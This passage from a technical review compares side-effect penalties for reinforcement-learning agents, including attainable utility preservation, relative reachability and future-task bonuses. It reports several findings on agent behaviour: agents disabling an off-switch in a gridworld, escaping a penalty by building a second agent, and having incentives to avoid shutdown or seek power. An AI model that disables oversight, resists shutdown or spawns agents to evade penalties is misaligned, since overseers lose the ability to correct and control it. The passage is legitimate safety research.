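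Averaging can also dilute the change in a relevant reward. Suppose only one reward in the set depends on the drain, and an ordinary step changes each of the others by 0.9. Spilling the solvent changes the drain reward by 10. The registration ratio for the spill is 2.2 with ten rewards, but only 1.11 with a hundred. The dirty detour earns 0.9 and the clean one 0.8, so no λ makes the agent choose the clean detour unless the ratio exceeds 1.125. The set of a hundred therefore fails to prevent the spill, even though one of its rewards depends on the drain.

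A designer could penalize the largest change in Q-value instead of the average. With exact Q-values, the spill would score 10 and an ordinary step 0.9, however many auxiliary rewards there were. But learned Q-values contain errors, and the largest change is often just the largest error. If a hundred networks make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 2.7, so harmless actions would carry a much higher penalty.

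### Rewards from related tasks

Turner and colleagues (2019) suggested using a few auxiliary rewards related to the agent's work. The designer would train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with the factory's equipment. An AUP agent with a more ambitious task would then use the Q-functions from those three tasks for its penalty. The penalty would register anything that made it harder to clean or make widgets, including kinds of damage the designer had not listed.

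Relevant auxiliary rewards should register small but important details better than random ones. A random encoder may ignore a cracked bearing in a machine, but an agent that has learned to make widgets with that machine has a reason to distinguish a cracked bearing from a working one. Relevant rewards also avoid the problem with averaging, since a few of them can replace many random ones.

The wording of each reward matters less than it might seem. If the cleaning task gave a point for each patch of dirt removed, a spill would raise its attainable utility by giving the agent more to clean. The penalty would still register the spill because it uses the absolute value of the change, while a version that penalized only losses would not.

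Turner and colleagues called the idea speculation and did not test it. The closest evidence is discouraging, since a SafeLife agent whose auxiliary reward was its own primary reward did about as much damage as an unpenalized agent. To help, a related task has to depend on things that the main task ignores. Lindner and colleagues also object that the designer still has to specify which tasks the agent might want to do in future. If those tasks all depend only on the factory floor, the penalty won't protect a river downstream.

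### Every state as a goal

Relative reachability avoids choosing rewards by treating every possible state as a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. In a world without chance, it is γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one that doing nothing would have produced, and averages the losses over all states:

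$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\;0\big)$$

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gave any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so the agent was penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Every push is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, but only one direction wedges the box in a corner. The older measure failed with every baseline, while relative reachability and AUP came close to the best possible score.

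Relative reachability averages over every state, so it has no gaps caused by the choice of rewards, but it still weights damage oddly. The ten presses that the robot can wreck but not repair have 1,024 combinations of working and wrecked presses. With γ = 1, wrecking the first press puts half of all combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Wrecking the last one removes only one combination, for a penalty of about 0.001. AUP with a random reward for each combination did the opposite and concentrated its penalty on the last few presses. Relative reachability therefore protects things well while they are plentiful, but gives almost no protection to the last survivor of a group when something else has already destroyed the rest.

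With γ = 1, the penalty also does not register anything the agent can undo. For example, it would not register a bystander shut in behind a box that the agent could pull away.

The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other, so the number of pairs to compute grows with the square of the number of states. A billion states have about 10¹⁸ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, but this brings back the problem of what the sample leaves out. They also suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback.

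Their treatment of delayed damage would also help AUP. After each action, they simulate a future in which the agent does nothing more, and they average the change in value over every later step instead of checking only one. The penalty would then register the opening of the solvent tap immediately. If the flood comes six steps later and γ is 0.97, it counts for 0.97⁶, or 83%, of its full size. But this requires a simulator that can predict the flood.

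### Being ready for a future task

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the premise that people mind side effects because they may want to use the same surroundings for something else. Their agent earns a bonus for staying able to do a second, unknown task. Every state is equally likely to be the goal of that task, and a goal n steps away is worth γⁿ.

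On its own, this bonus encourages the agent to interfere. In a level called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person. Once the person has eaten, no future task can involve the dish, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. A goal that is n steps from the real agent and m steps from the reference agent is worth

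$$\gamma^{\max(n,m)}$$

If γ is 0.9 and a goal is three steps from the real agent and five from the reference agent, the goal is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the real agent gains nothing by moving closer. If the reference agent can't reach the goal because the person has eaten the dish, the goal is worth nothing to either agent. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without chance events, no behavior earns a larger bonus than doing nothing. They also show that, in that case, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

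The tests used five levels. The figures show how often per episode the agent interfered with the dish (in Sushi) or caused a side effect (in the other four).

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
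| Future tasks, learned values | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With exact values, the method made no mistakes, but it ran out of memory on a gridworld with three boxes. The learned version used one network that takes the goal as an input, which takes much less computation than a separate network for each goal. In the largest level, this version left about a third of the side effects.

Unlike the SafeLife experiments, the level with two boxes helps separate the effects of coverage from those of bad value estimates. Both versions drew their goals from the states of the same level, but the exact version caused no side effects and the learned version caused 0.53 per episode. Most of that difference probably comes from learning, although the exact version also had ten times as many training episodes and a higher discount factor.

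The network's design may have contributed too. It summarizes the agent's current state in five numbers before combining them with the goal. Like a SafeLife encoder with few latent dimensions, this limits what the penalty can register, however many goals the designer adds. Krakovna and colleagues also tried 10 and 50 numbers but settled on five, so a larger summary evidently did not help with that amount of training.

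Unlike AUP's one-step comparison, comparing the agent with one that has been idle since the start gives an agent that opens the front door a reason to close it before the wind breaks a vase. But it may also give the agent a reason to undo its own work, as when it puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues proposed giving the task reward for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear finishing point, that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also outweigh the penalty for side effects, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

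### The agent's own reward

Turner's proposal from 2020 goes in the opposite direction. It drops the auxiliary set and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to earn its own primary reward. Let V(a) be the most primary reward the agent could still collect after taking action a, not counting the immediate reward for a itself. The penalty is

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{\max\big(V(a)-V(\varnothing),\;0\big)}{\text{loss from one step of doing nothing}}$$

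The agent can collect reward now or lose abilities without penalty, but it is penalized for gaining abilities. Dividing the penalty by the loss from inaction keeps it meaningful for a very capable agent, whose attainable utility may barely change whatever it does.

This closes the auxiliary loophole, because an agent can't get better at earning its primary reward without changing its measured ability to do so. In the off-switch gridworld, Turner found that the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the original one-step formula. The agent can still get around the penalty by building a second agent.

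However, the new penalty covers far less than the old one, because it does not register damage that leaves the agent's own task unaffected. For Krakovna's virus-designing AI, the penalty would discourage reading biology textbooks, because that would make the AI better at its task. Accidentally releasing a virus would not make the AI better at designing viruses, so a pandemic would add nothing to the penalty.

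Earlier in the same exchange, Turner explained why he wanted to solve power-seeking before smaller side effects. He thinks very intelligent systems may do most of their harm by seeking power. A smart enough system might leave vases alone because breaking them would get it into trouble, at least while people still have power over it. A method also can't prevent both problems unless it prevents power-seeking. He agreed that the approach was "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife.

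His argument justifies working on power-seeking, but it doesn't apply to the laboratory example, where the harm is an accident and the agent gains no power. Another commenter doubted that the idea was clear, asking whether a factory manager who must make paperclips without becoming more able to make them may repair a broken machine or find a better source of steel. Turner said these were good questions and left them for later. This penalty could at most supplement an auxiliary set.

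### Scorers for named concerns

Overman and Bayati keep AUP's formula but replace the Q-functions with any functions that score actions, such as a language model that rates how honest an action is. The penalty adds up how far an action's scores differ from those of a safe baseline action. This can cover things that the agent's own abilities don't reflect, such as whether it lies to someone or takes away their choices. The designer has to name the concerns, but "harm to people" is much easier to write down than a list of every way to harm them.

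They also adjust λ automatically from the harm they observe. After each step,

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\eta\,(\text{observed harm}-\text{target rate})$$

With a step size η of 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in ten is a violation.

One test of the method used a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the possible actions, and five copies of a smaller model scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average game reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Rewards varied by seven or eight points between runs, so the drop in reward may be due to chance. An agent that always took the least harmful action earned 35.0.

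Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, but their proof assumes that every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero, which excludes complete coverage gaps. In the example with nearby and distant units, the distant plan had no penalty and beat every alternative at any λ. If the designer saw the damage, each step would raise λ by 0.09 and rule out a growing number of harmless plans, while the agent carried on with the distant one. Even when every penalty is positive, the B/κ condition means that a very small one can require a huge λ.

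When damage goes unobserved, the rule instead counts the step as clean and lowers λ, so the agent becomes less cautious while it pollutes the river. The game result can't show how serious this problem is, because the five scorers measured mostly the same harms as the violation labels. A harm missed by both would have affected neither the penalty nor λ.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

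Instead of sampling rewards, a designer can have the agent prepare for the worst one that fits what the designer knows. Liu and colleagues assume that the written reward has a known correlation r with the true one under some reference policy, such as the behavior of current operators. They then train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst reward function that fits this assumption. After rescaling rewards so that the reference policy averages 0 with a variance of 1, the agent maximizes

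$$r\,\bar R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar R^2}$$

Here R̄ is the agent's average written reward, and χ² measures how differently the agent and the reference policy divide their time among actions and situations. Each unit of the second square root subtracts about half a unit of reward when r = 0.9 and about three units when r = 0.3.

The χ² term rises steeply when the agent does something the reference policy rarely does. If the agent spends half its time on something that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time, the square root of χ² is about 4.9. If the reference share is 0.01%, it is about 50. The term could penalize the solvent spill even without any reward for the drain, since careful operators would almost never take that route. It would also penalize a harmless shortcut that the operators had never tried.

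This method has the widest coverage in principle of those discussed here, because the worst case ranges over every reward function that fits the assumed correlation. But it depends on a good reference policy. If the operators regularly pour solvent down the drain, the agent can do the same with little penalty. The designer must also choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values for each task, and the ones they settled on ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

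In tests, their agents had better worst-case scores than the earlier baseline method and stayed competitive on the true reward. In a language-model task, an ensemble of learned rewards improved only slightly on the reference policy. This is some evidence that adding more rewards doesn't help much by itself, although those rewards were not random.

The guarantee covers only agents that stick to behavior the reference policy sometimes shows. Outside that range, the imagined reward can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent should stay inside it, provided that a trained network can detect when behavior is unfamiliar. In two of the tasks the network detected no unfamiliar behavior, and Liu and colleagues say that it may have missed rare events. They also left runs with unfamiliar behavior out of the worst-case scores, so those scores don't show what happens in the least familiar situations.

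### Wider coverage can leave the agent idle

A penalty that depends on more of the world also reacts to more harmless actions. When the auxiliary rewards include the lamp, the yellow square and the drain, the penalty is 0.3 for the clean detour and 3.6 for each of the two harmful routes, and the robot chooses the detour for any λ between about 0.06 and 2.7. Suppose the designer adds rewards for dust, air currents and the exact position of every crate, and these raise the penalty on all three routes by 2.7. The differences between the penalties stay the same, but the registration ratio for the harmful routes drops from 12 to about 2, and the robot stops working once λ passes 0.27 instead of 2.7.

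Lindner and colleagues add that this problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting consequences. A robot with a crude model of the factory predicts that walking changes nothing else. One with an excellent physics engine predicts thousands of small changes from each step, which can all add to the penalty. A coarser model would hide these changes, but the agent needs a good model to foresee real damage. They suggest comparing probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures, though in 2021 they knew of no working version of this approach. If next month's weather is equally uncertain whether or not the robot walks across the room, walking would have almost no effect on this measure.

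Penalizing gains as well as losses also widens coverage, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone.

A penalty can also stop an agent from doing something useful even when the agent keeps working. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built small gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child trapped inside. Their agent earns reward only for reaching a goal. In one level, a vat with a person in it stands on the shortest route. An unpenalized agent smashed the vat to get past, which freed the person, 98.7% of the time. An agent with a penalty based on random rewards smashed the vat and freed the person 0.3% of the time.

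The unpenalized agent freed the trapped person only when that person was on its shortest route, so it wasn't trying to help. The penalty removed a lucky side effect, just as it would discourage a chemical plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Tong and colleagues fixed this by applying the same random rewards to the other person. They calculated how each action would change the Q-values from that person's position, and rewarded the agent for raising them. The agent then freed the person 99.8% of the time in both of these levels. In a similar level where nobody was trapped, it still left 99.2% of the vats intact. This also covers other people's options, which AUP leaves out. The method assumes the agent knows where the person is and the person can do roughly what the agent can. The agent also has to learn from experience what being stuck in a vat is like, and few designers could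 let a real robot learn about danger that way.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a cautious agent could also stay useful by asking the designer for advice when the penalty is high, instead of giving up on the action. The designer could then approve the harmless shortcut and the rescue, but would have to answer more questions as the penalty covers more effects. Asking would not help with the effects the penalty still misses, because an action that adds nothing to the penalty would not prompt a question.
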